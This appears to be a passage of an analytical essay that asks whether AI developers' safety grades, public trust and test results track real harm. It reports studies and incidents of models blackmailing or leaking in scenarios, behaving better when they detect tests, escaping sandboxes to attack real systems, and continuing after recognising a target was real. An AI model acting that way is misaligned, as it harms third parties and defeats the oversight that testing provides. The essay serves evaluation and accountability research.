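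Almost any weighting of the six domains would leave the top four companies in the same order. By the published letter grades, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI does at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta in all six. (OpenAI is narrowly ahead in risk assessment, where the top three all have a C+.) The weights do matter lower down. xAI beats DeepSeek in three domains but loses to it on current harms, so a reviewer who cared mostly about current harms would swap them.

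Such a consistent order could also be due to a halo effect. The reviewers could see which company they were grading, and a reviewer who already thought Anthropic was more careful than the others might have read ambiguous evidence in its favor in every domain. The grades would then partly measure Anthropic's reputation among experts.

### Graders with a cause

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the regulation of AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, complains that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the December 2025 edition. Two months later, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI rules. Some of the reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth group that advocates regulation, and David Krueger, a professor at the University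 of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" when the latest grades came out.

Strict grading lowers every company's marks without changing the ranking, but a bias towards companies that share the graders' opinions would change it. Another of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the total score. Reviewers criticised Mistral for playing down the risks of frontier AI, so if those risks are small, as Mistral believes, it lost marks for holding a correct view.

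This bias probably hasn't changed the companies' order much. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety in the published table, so that domain does little to separate them beyond giving the top three a small lead. Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive signed the superintelligence statement. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, their highest scorer, for its military work. The institute's views better explain why every grade is so low than why Anthropic's is higher than Meta's.

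The Future of Life Institute says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This gives companies a reason to improve whatever the reviewers can see, which is the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. The Index's web page lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would be hard to follow, such as letting an independent auditor check compliance or taking away executives' power to overrule safety staff. But Z.ai could publish a whistleblower policy in an afternoon, and a higher grade for doing so would be weak evidence of what happens when somebody uses it.

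### Whether better policies go with less harm

The Index's current harms domain is supposed to cover outcomes instead of policies. If good policies reduce harm, companies should rank similarly on current harms and on safety frameworks. The rank correlation between the two is 0.74 across the nine companies, but this comes almost entirely from the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other six, the correlation is 0.06.

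Meta has the best framework of those six and a D− for harm. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, but each has a C− for harm, the best in the group. Their products may cause less harm, or the American press and courts may have scrutinized the two companies less.

The domain's name is also a little misleading. Four of its nine indicators are benchmark results, which measure how a model behaves in tests. Three cover product features: watermarks, privacy settings, and protection against users retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Only the last two, on major incidents and military use, deal directly with events in the world. The institute added both in 2026 and acknowledges that the domain probably understates real harm.

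The benchmark evidence is also incomplete. None of the four benchmark indicators had results for Meta's current model, so Meta's D− is based on the other five indicators. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a published average of 0.87 on a Stanford safety benchmark, but it scored 0.00 on one of the five component tests, which measures social bias. The published average is correct only if that zero is excluded. Including it would lower the average to 0.70, just above Mistral's 0.67. The zero is probably a technical failure, since that test requires answers to match exactly, but a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know there was a problem.

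xAI shows how much depends on the reviewers' judgement. On a set of tests run by the Center for AI Safety, its model had the third-best average of the eight tested, ahead of Gemini. Reviewers nevertheless gave xAI an F for current harms, after reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. It's hard to quarrel with that decision. But someone who weighted all nine indicators equally would have reached a kinder grade from the same evidence, so the domain can't settle whether careful policies prevent harm.

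### Comparing the grades with public trust

Six developers appear in both the Safety Index and Morning Consult's survey of March and April 2026. The table ranks them by net trust among all adults and by their overall grade.

| Company (name used in the survey) | Net trust | Trust rank | Grade rank | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | +23 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
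| Meta (Meta AI) | +8 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Anthropic | +8 | 3.5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | about −2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 12.5, so Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12.5) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.64.

Two of the inputs are a little uncertain. Laughlin's chart doesn't label the share of people who trust xAI "a lot", but about 3% would bring xAI's total to 100%. Meta AI and Anthropic are tied only because of rounding. Ranking Meta AI higher, as Laughlin does, would lower the correlation to 0.54, and ranking Anthropic higher would raise it to 0.71. The survey uses a company name for OpenAI and a product name for Google, but this makes no difference here because ChatGPT, with net trust of +18, would also come second.

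With only six companies, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.64 about one time in ten. The correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. A correlation of 0.64 would be significant only with eleven or more companies.

Counting only people with an opinion moves Anthropic up to second place, behind Gemini, and raises the correlation to 0.77, which is still too low to rule out chance. One could also try other grades, or leave out DeepSeek and xAI, the two least trusted of the six.

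| Grades compared with net trust | Six companies, all adults | Six companies, adults with an opinion | Without DeepSeek and xAI, all adults | Without DeepSeek and xAI, adults with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index, overall | 0.64 | 0.77 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Safety Index, current harms | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Transparency Index | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

One figure, 0.89 for the Transparency Index, just reaches the threshold. It is weak evidence, because it is the highest result from six comparisons that included all six companies, and hardly anyone who answered the survey can have known which developers disclose the languages in their training data.

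Among all adults, the correlation disappears when DeepSeek and xAI are excluded (right-hand columns). Americans as a whole trust the four companies with better grades more than the two with failing ones, but they don't rank those four the way the experts do. People with an opinion come closer to the experts' ranking, though with only four companies, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

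Americans may distrust DeepSeek and xAI for reasons that have little to do with safety practice, though the survey included no question about why. DeepSeek is Chinese, and many people have strong feelings about Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The reports about Grok's images could also have lowered trust in xAI, which would be a reaction to a real safety failure.

If the grades are roughly right, a successful race to the top can't explain the weak correlation either. The grades range from 0.33 to 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, so the companies are spread out, and none is near the top.

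### Changes over a year

Another test is whether trust and grades move together over time. Morning Consult measured changes in trust from April 2025 to April 2026. The closest match in the Index is the change between its July 2025 and July 2026 editions, a period that starts and ends about three months later.

| Company | Change in net trust | Change in overall grade | Current harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|
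| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | +6.0 | +0.25 | C+ to C |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | +0.02 | B− to B− |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | +0.10 | D to D− |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | +0.18 | B to C |
| Meta (Meta AI) | −5.0 | +0.26 | D+ to D− |
| xAI | −5.5 | −0.58 | D+ to F |

Overall grades rose at five of the six companies, while trust fell at four. xAI's trust and grade both fell, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Gemini gained trust and Google DeepMind's grade improved, though the company stayed in third place. Meta lost five points of trust while its grade rose more than any other company's, and it climbed from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in July 2026.

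The rank correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.2, which is close to zero, and a small difference in one grade can change it a lot. If Google DeepMind's grade had risen by 0.02 more, the company would have overtaken Meta as the biggest improver and the correlation would have been 0.43.

Changes in the current harms grade fit much better, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Meta is no longer an exception, because its current harms grade fell even as its framework and governance grades improved. This would make sense if people notice lawsuits and scandals in the news but never hear that a company has published a better framework. If so, a company could improve its policies for a year without gaining any public trust, which would be discouraging for anyone hoping to use that trust to reward good practice.

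But the evidence for this is thin. The figure falls short of 0.89, and it is one of several comparisons that could have been made. Sampling error could account for the small changes in trust at OpenAI and Anthropic, and letter grades are a coarse measure. The 2026 reviewers also had to consider the two new indicators in that domain, so some grades may have fallen because the test changed. The changed test can't be the whole explanation, because Cumming reported that grades for current harms were already much lower in December 2025, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT.

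The Transparency Index is even less suited to measuring change. Its average fell from 58 to 41 between 2024 and 2025, but the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made many of the others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and the company released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

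### What agreement or disagreement would show

Even if a future survey covering twenty developers found a correlation of 0.9 between trust and safety grades, the public might not be perceiving safety. Company size alone could produce the correlation, even if nobody outside the industry had ever thought about model testing. Large, established companies can afford safety teams and long reports, which raise their grades, and people tend to trust their familiar names and polished products.

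People might also have learned the grades from the news. News organisations including the New York Times and the Guardian have covered the Index, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places in the July 2025 edition, well before Morning Consult's survey. If readers trust a company because of its grade, their trust will follow the grade even when it is wrong. The institute's reputational pressure is meant to influence trust in this way, which would be good if the grades were accurate, but a correlation between trust and grades couldn't show that they were.

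An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could describe two developers' testing, security and governance without naming them, and ask people which they trusted more. If people preferred the more careful company when it was anonymous but not when it was named, they would be able to recognise good practice but lack information about which companies follow it.

Low awareness can make the two rankings disagree even when people judge well. Only about half as many Americans have an opinion of Anthropic as of Gemini. If equal numbers had an opinion of each, and opinions of Anthropic split as they do now, its net trust would be about +16 instead of +8, which would put it clearly in second place. Assuming the same split is generous, because the people who know Anthropic today are unusually well educated, and those who hear of it later may like it less.

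The public may also care about different things from the experts. In the separate survey Laughlin reports from May 2026, the most common complaints about AI companies were that people had used their products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). Only 20% saw a real risk that AI would end human civilisation. The Safety Index has a domain for existential safety, but only one of its 37 indicators covers user privacy and none covers jobs. Someone who distrusts an AI company because it might put them out of work is worried about a real harm, but a better safety grade would give them no reason to change their mind.

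## Model tests and incident records

No published study appears to have compared developers' trust scores or safety grades from one year with the harm their models caused in the next, which would directly test whether better-regarded developers have safer systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) comes closest. It linked 320 recorded incidents to 47 AI vendors and checked whether the vendors' policies on reporting security flaws covered the kinds of problem that had occurred. Because it compared the kinds of problem, it can't show whether vendors with better policies had fewer incidents.

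For now, anyone who wants an answer has to piece it together from tests run on several developers' models and from records of past incidents.

### How different developers' models behave in tests

Developers test safety internally but seldom publish results that can be compared, so outsiders have to run most of these comparisons themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) checked which of nine safety and responsibility benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported. Only Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.5, reported results on more than two.

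In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the widest recent comparison, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested about 40 models from 12 developers. To measure resistance to misuse, they made 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks. On a scale where 1 is safest, models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored as high as 0.98 or 0.99, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.37 and Mistral Large 0.09. They also tested the models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions, DeepSeek-V3 in 81%, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 30% and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Anthropic's models had near-perfect scores.

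Newer models acting as agents also differ widely in safety. *ActBench* (2026) gave them malicious tasks, each paired with a harmless version, and kept the surrounding software and tools the same. On the malicious tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had a safety score of 0.72 out of 1, Grok 4.5 had 0.13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 0.05. All three scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on the harmless versions, so the gap isn't due to some models being less able to carry out the tasks. Even Claude scored below 0.5 on two of the 15 kinds of risky behaviour.

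*The Shadow Self* (2026) covers more of the companies that people rate in surveys. It tested 21 models in 1,396 scenarios and recorded how often they behaved riskily when they had one of four motives: a conflict between goals, avoiding oversight, gaining power or taking a shortcut. The table averages the four rates for one recent model from each developer.

| Developer (model) | Risky behaviour (%) | Safety Index grade | Net trust, all adults |
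|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 4.5) | 9.8 | 2.66 | +8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 17.9 | 2.28 | +9 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 22.6 | 2.01 | +23 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 23.6 | 0.47 | 0 |

The test results put the four companies in the same order as the experts' grades. The test order matches public trust much less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.2 among all adults and 0.4 among adults with an opinion, mostly because Gemini is the most trusted but ranks third on the tests. Four companies are too few to rule out chance, but the other two studies also agree with the grades, since the companies with failing grades did worst in both.

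This is the best evidence so far that the grades are related to how models behave, but it has weaknesses. The grades and the tests aren't fully independent, because benchmark results count towards the Safety Index. The relationship also seems to be recent. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1 both averaged 20.8% in the same study, although Anthropic had introduced its safety framework more than a year earlier. Someone who chose Claude 3.7 because of Anthropic's reputation would have got a model that behaved about as riskily as OpenAI's.

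The ranking also depends on what counts as safety. In a test of 26 models reported by Stanford HAI, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 22%, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. This rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it could have admitted ignorance. A hospital might reasonably care more about hallucination than about blackmail in a fictional office, and would then rank xAI first.

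A model sometimes causes little harm in a test because it does very little. *SEAM* (2026) tested models that operate a computer, again pairing harmful tasks with harmless ones. GPT-6.1 carried out the harmful action in 3.6% of runs on its low-effort setting and 0.2% on its high-effort setting, but 94.7% of the high-effort runs never finished. Among finished runs, the harmful share was about 5% on the low setting and 4% on the high one, where it reflects a single harmful run. Claude Opus 5.5 did no harm in any run, but it left about a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

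### How scoring changes the results

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), two researchers at MIT, showed in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that a safety score can depend heavily on how answers are marked. They took five popular benchmarks, all of which draw on AI companies' usage policies, and used each benchmark's automated marker on the answers to all five sets of questions. On one set, the benchmark's own marker rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the marker with the strictest standard of evidence, which required specific harmful details, rated 12% of the same answers unsafe.

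The study tested 13 small models that anyone can download. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whichever combination the researchers used, but one model in the middle moved across nine of the 13 ranks. If frontier models behave similarly, a test can probably separate Anthropic from Mistral but shouldn't be relied on to rank companies with middling scores. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

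Scoring rules can also give models high marks for something other than safety. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main score, better than five of the 21 models they tested. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and rather weak model from Meta, got the highest safety score of 18 models on this benchmark, possibly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe.

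Safety scores can also vary widely between one developer's models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.77 on AgentHarm, while its GPT-4o mini scored 0.31. But GPT-4o mini did well (0.89) on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. A customer told that OpenAI's models are safe would therefore need to know which models and which dangers the claim covers.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

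Ren and colleagues found that a developer can also improve some safety scores without doing any safety work. Later studies build on their method.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, from school mathematics to medical questions, and rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. This sum captured 71% of the variation between the chat models, so it is fair to call it general capability. Mixtral 8x22B, a strong model for its time, scored 4.85, and a tiny version of Qwen scored −7.56. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

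| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| TAP | resists automated jailbreaks | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids unethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
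| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. TruthfulQA was thus no more distinct from general ability than one ability test is from another. (GPQA is an ability test by any normal standard, but researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.)

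Scores tended to rise with capability on benchmarks that test what a model knows about ethics, and to fall on those that measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that pattern without checking, since similar-sounding tests can correlate with capability very differently. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was 0.77 for questions that supply enough information to answer and −0.37 for questions that don't. Google DeepMind had reported results on the first group of questions as a safety measure.

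The Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, with a stated confidence of 90% on every answer, and another is right 60% of the time, with a stated confidence of 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24.

In later work, Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard knowledge test under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another, so the result can depend on the scoring rule as well as the benchmark. Among their first 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. With 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

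The study's most useful result for judging developers is that differences between companies remained after adjusting for capability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of the company was 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks. No company contributed more than eight models, and the study doesn't show what caused the differences. Still, the results suggest that companies differ in something besides capability that a safety reputation could track.

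### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose Corvale's model does harm in 10% of risky situations, but detects 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will measure a harm rate of 2%. If a competitor's model never detects a test and does harm in 5% of risky situations, its measured rate will be more than twice Corvale's, although it does harm half as often outside tests.

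Tests can also overstate risk. After some of its models attacked real systems during hacking exercises in 2026, Anthropic recreated the most worrying case in a simulation. Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They may have held back in a real setting, in which case 30% overestimates how often they would cause real harm. But Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation during the original incident, when it was attacking a real system.

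Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer, so the model's own answers are not conclusive evidence.

### What incident databases count

Records of real harm avoid this problem because they cover what happened outside tests. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) described it as a way to stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes, modelled on aviation's shared records of failures. Members of the public can submit cases, which editors review (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Stanford HAI considers the records reliable but skewed towards English-language media and conspicuous events.

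The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news in many languages. It logged 435 in January 2026 alone. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Both show a steep rise, but the totals depend on the collection method, and a rise could come from wider use or more press interest as well as from worse systems.

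A third repository, AIAAIC, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), so harm that nobody hears about is excluded. Many public incidents also can't be used to judge any developer. Of three incidents from 2025 that Stanford HAI describes, one involved Grok. The other two were frauds, a series of fake videos of a Chinese actor and a wave of imitation shopping websites, and Stanford HAI's account doesn't identify whose AI the criminals used.

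Raw counts also don't adjust for how much people use each system. Suppose Corvale has 10 million users and 20 recorded incidents in a year, and its largest competitor has 100 million users and 60 incidents. The competitor has three times as many incidents, so a newspaper could reasonably call its record the worst in the industry. But its rate is 0.6 incidents per million users, while Corvale's is 2 per million, more than three times as high.

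The number of users is only a rough measure of exposure. If the competitor's users each spend a fifth as much time with the product as Corvale's do, adjusting for time raises its rate to the equivalent of 3 per million, which makes Corvale the safer of the two. Developers know how much people use their models and for what, but outsiders usually don't, so outsiders can't make this adjustment properly. Incident counts also ignore severity, so a rude chatbot counts as much as a death.

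Incident counts also depend on who is looking for incidents, which is why Corvale's record got worse after it hired a safety team. If two developers' models each cause 100 incidents a year, and one developer publishes the 60 it finds in its logs while journalists discover 10 at the other, the more careful developer will appear six times as dangerous.

Safety test results need a similar correction before they can be used to predict harm. Tests often consist entirely of malicious requests, which most customers never make. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends adjusting test results for how common each situation is in real use, and using the word "probability" only for the adjusted figures. It also distinguishes the safety of a model from the safety of the whole system, which includes safeguards such as filters and monitoring. This distinction matters for several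 of the best-known incidents of 2026.

### Who disclosed the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic started searching its own test records two days later and had found three incidents by 24 July. It began telling the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

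An outside partner had built the tests, which were hacking exercises. A misconfiguration gave the models an internet connection they should not have had, and they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publication had not noticed the intrusions. Without the search, these incidents might never have become public.

Anthropic published an account of three incidents a week after starting its search, but it had been slow to notice them. The earliest dated from April, and the company began looking only after a competitor's disclosure. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, compared with 141,006 test runs in the first search, and found nothing else as serious.

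The first search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and it found six harmful ones, or about one in 23,500. This low rate is weak evidence of what a model does once it has found a real system. Four of the six runs made up a single incident, and in all four Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and kept attacking.

Anthropic also retracted part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It also admitted that its checks before release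 had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

The developer with the best safety grade had failed to check that its test environments were sealed and had not monitored them closely enough, and its first account was more favorable to its models than the evidence supported. It also looked for the problem, disclosed it, corrected its account, and gave METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation. The failures and the response are both part of its safety practice, and a single grade or incident count can't show both. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported a further disclosure that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, and that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

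OpenAI found its next incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained access to the public internet, which the company's controls should have prevented. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Within a week, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reported the company's own account. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause lasted until 1 October.

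OpenAI wrote in that account that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and this one relied on a false premise. That is a serious failing, particularly two months after the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI also stopped work on its best models for about a week and a half, which must have been expensive. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to do that over an incident that outsiders might never have discovered.

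In xAI's case, outsiders reported the problems. Around the start of 2026, users and journalists reported that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. Grok posts publicly on the social network X, so anyone could see the problem without waiting for xAI to search its logs. In July 2025, according to Stanford HAI, users spread screenshots of Grok praising Hitler within hours of an update that had relaxed its filters. xAI then removed the posts, suspended Grok's text replies for a time and issued a statement. The speed of discovery in these cases is therefore not evidence that xAI monitors Grok well.

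A simple tally of these 2026 cases would give Anthropic at least four incidents, OpenAI two and xAI one. Yet only the Grok episode involved a product on general release, and it probably hurt far more people than the others combined. The Anthropic incidents happened in tests that deliberately left out the safeguards included in customers' versions. Anthropic later found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones, although the company was testing its own filters.

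Anthropic has urged other developers to search their records in the same way. Until they do, and report how many records they searched, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has had no incidents or has never looked for them.

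## Voluntary promises compared with later conduct

Outsiders can check a company's later conduct against its promises. AI companies have made many promises, and researchers have studied the eight commitments to the Biden White House most closely. Seven companies signed these in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024.

### Commitments to the White House and in Seoul

The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, protect model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model), reward outsiders who report flaws and publish what their models can and can't do. Much of the wording was vague, such as the promise to "commit generally" to protecting children.

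*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues. They accepted only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four. Scores varied even more between indicators than between companies.

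| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
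| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its company scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google must have met one each, for a total of 8 out of a possible 48. Companies scored next lowest on rewards for reporting flaws, where the average was 34% and half of them scored zero.

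This fits the prediction that companies will more often keep promises that anyone can check. But some of the pattern comes from the scoring method, because a company gets a zero for any promise it keeps without publishing evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Suppose Corvale keeps 24 of the 30 promises and documents 15, while a competitor keeps 18 and documents them all. Corvale scores 50% and the competitor 60%. The need for secrecy can partly excuse a lack of published evidence on security, but it is a poor excuse on rewards for reporting flaws, since people won't respond to a reward they haven't heard of.

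Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made images and sound, many because they don't make any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The first companies to sign averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. These comparisons are nearly the same because all six Forum members were among the seven first signers. The other first signer, Inflection, scored 37%, much like a late signer. This is only one company, but it suggests that signing early doesn't explain the higher scores. Wealth doesn't seem to explain them either, since Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%. Forum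 membership may have helped directly, because it was the main way to earn the point for sharing information about risks.

The scores don't show whether the promises changed what companies did, either. Every company reports what its models can do, but it would probably have done that without a promise, because those reports advertise the models.

The scores also stop at the end of 2024. In November 2026, more than three years after promising the White House to protect its model weights, Anthropic said it was delaying its next model partly to improve the security around them. Anthropic was one of the three highest scorers on this commitment, so a good score for having security measures evidently didn't mean they would be good enough for the next model. The delay isn't an admission of a broken promise, since more capable models attract more skilled thieves.

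The promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because they came with a deadline. The companies were to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the large American developers met the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, still had no framework when the Safety Index came out in July 2026. Publishing a framework was also easier than writing a good one, as the low marks that Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks show.

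The Seoul signatories also made the much harder promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

### The promise to pause

The best-known voluntary promise was in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, but not for ordinary commercial competition.

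Other developers followed with their own versions. Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was still above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk was still above "high". Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or take extra precautions, which meant it could continue without pausing. In February 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce.

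The companies then began to make their promises depend on what their competitors did. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower the safeguards it required if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to ensure that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

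Anthropic went furthest in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group. According to TIME, Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its detailed safety plans became goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it promised to grade its own progress towards them. The revision also strengthened the policy in some ways, by adding risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

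Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. Biology was the main example, because models passed the quick tests, and longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that no company could yet protect its models from the most capable states without help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

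The most common reason across companies is that stopping alone does little good if competitors carry on. Whether that is true depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose Corvale's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful competitor's has a 5% chance. If each model could cause a catastrophe independently, the total risk is about 6.9%, and Corvale would cut it to 5% by stopping. Stopping would fail to help only if it made the competitor's model much more dangerous. Suppose instead that the risk comes only from the first company to reach some decisive level of ability, and that each is equally likely to get there first. The risk is then 3.5%, the average of the two, and Corvale would raise it to 5% by stopping.

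Misuse by criminals looks more like the first case, because each additional model gives them another chance. People who worry about a single company or AI system gaining lasting control tend to have the second case in mind. The argument is therefore a better excuse for breaking some pauses than others. It also holds only if Corvale is right that it is the more careful company, and its competitor probably believes the same about itself.

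Competition wasn't new in 2026 either, since Anthropic had competitors when it made the original pledge. It acknowledges that it knew one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and it had hoped that governments would be helping by then. The ambiguous test results are a better reason for revising the policy, because nobody could be sure of them in advance, though they could also be a reason to pause for longer.

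Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) accused the companies of changing the standards they had set for themselves. They also noted that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all went from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence work. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), "Boy oh boy has that changed." Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. This argument again appeals to competition, here between countries rather than companies.

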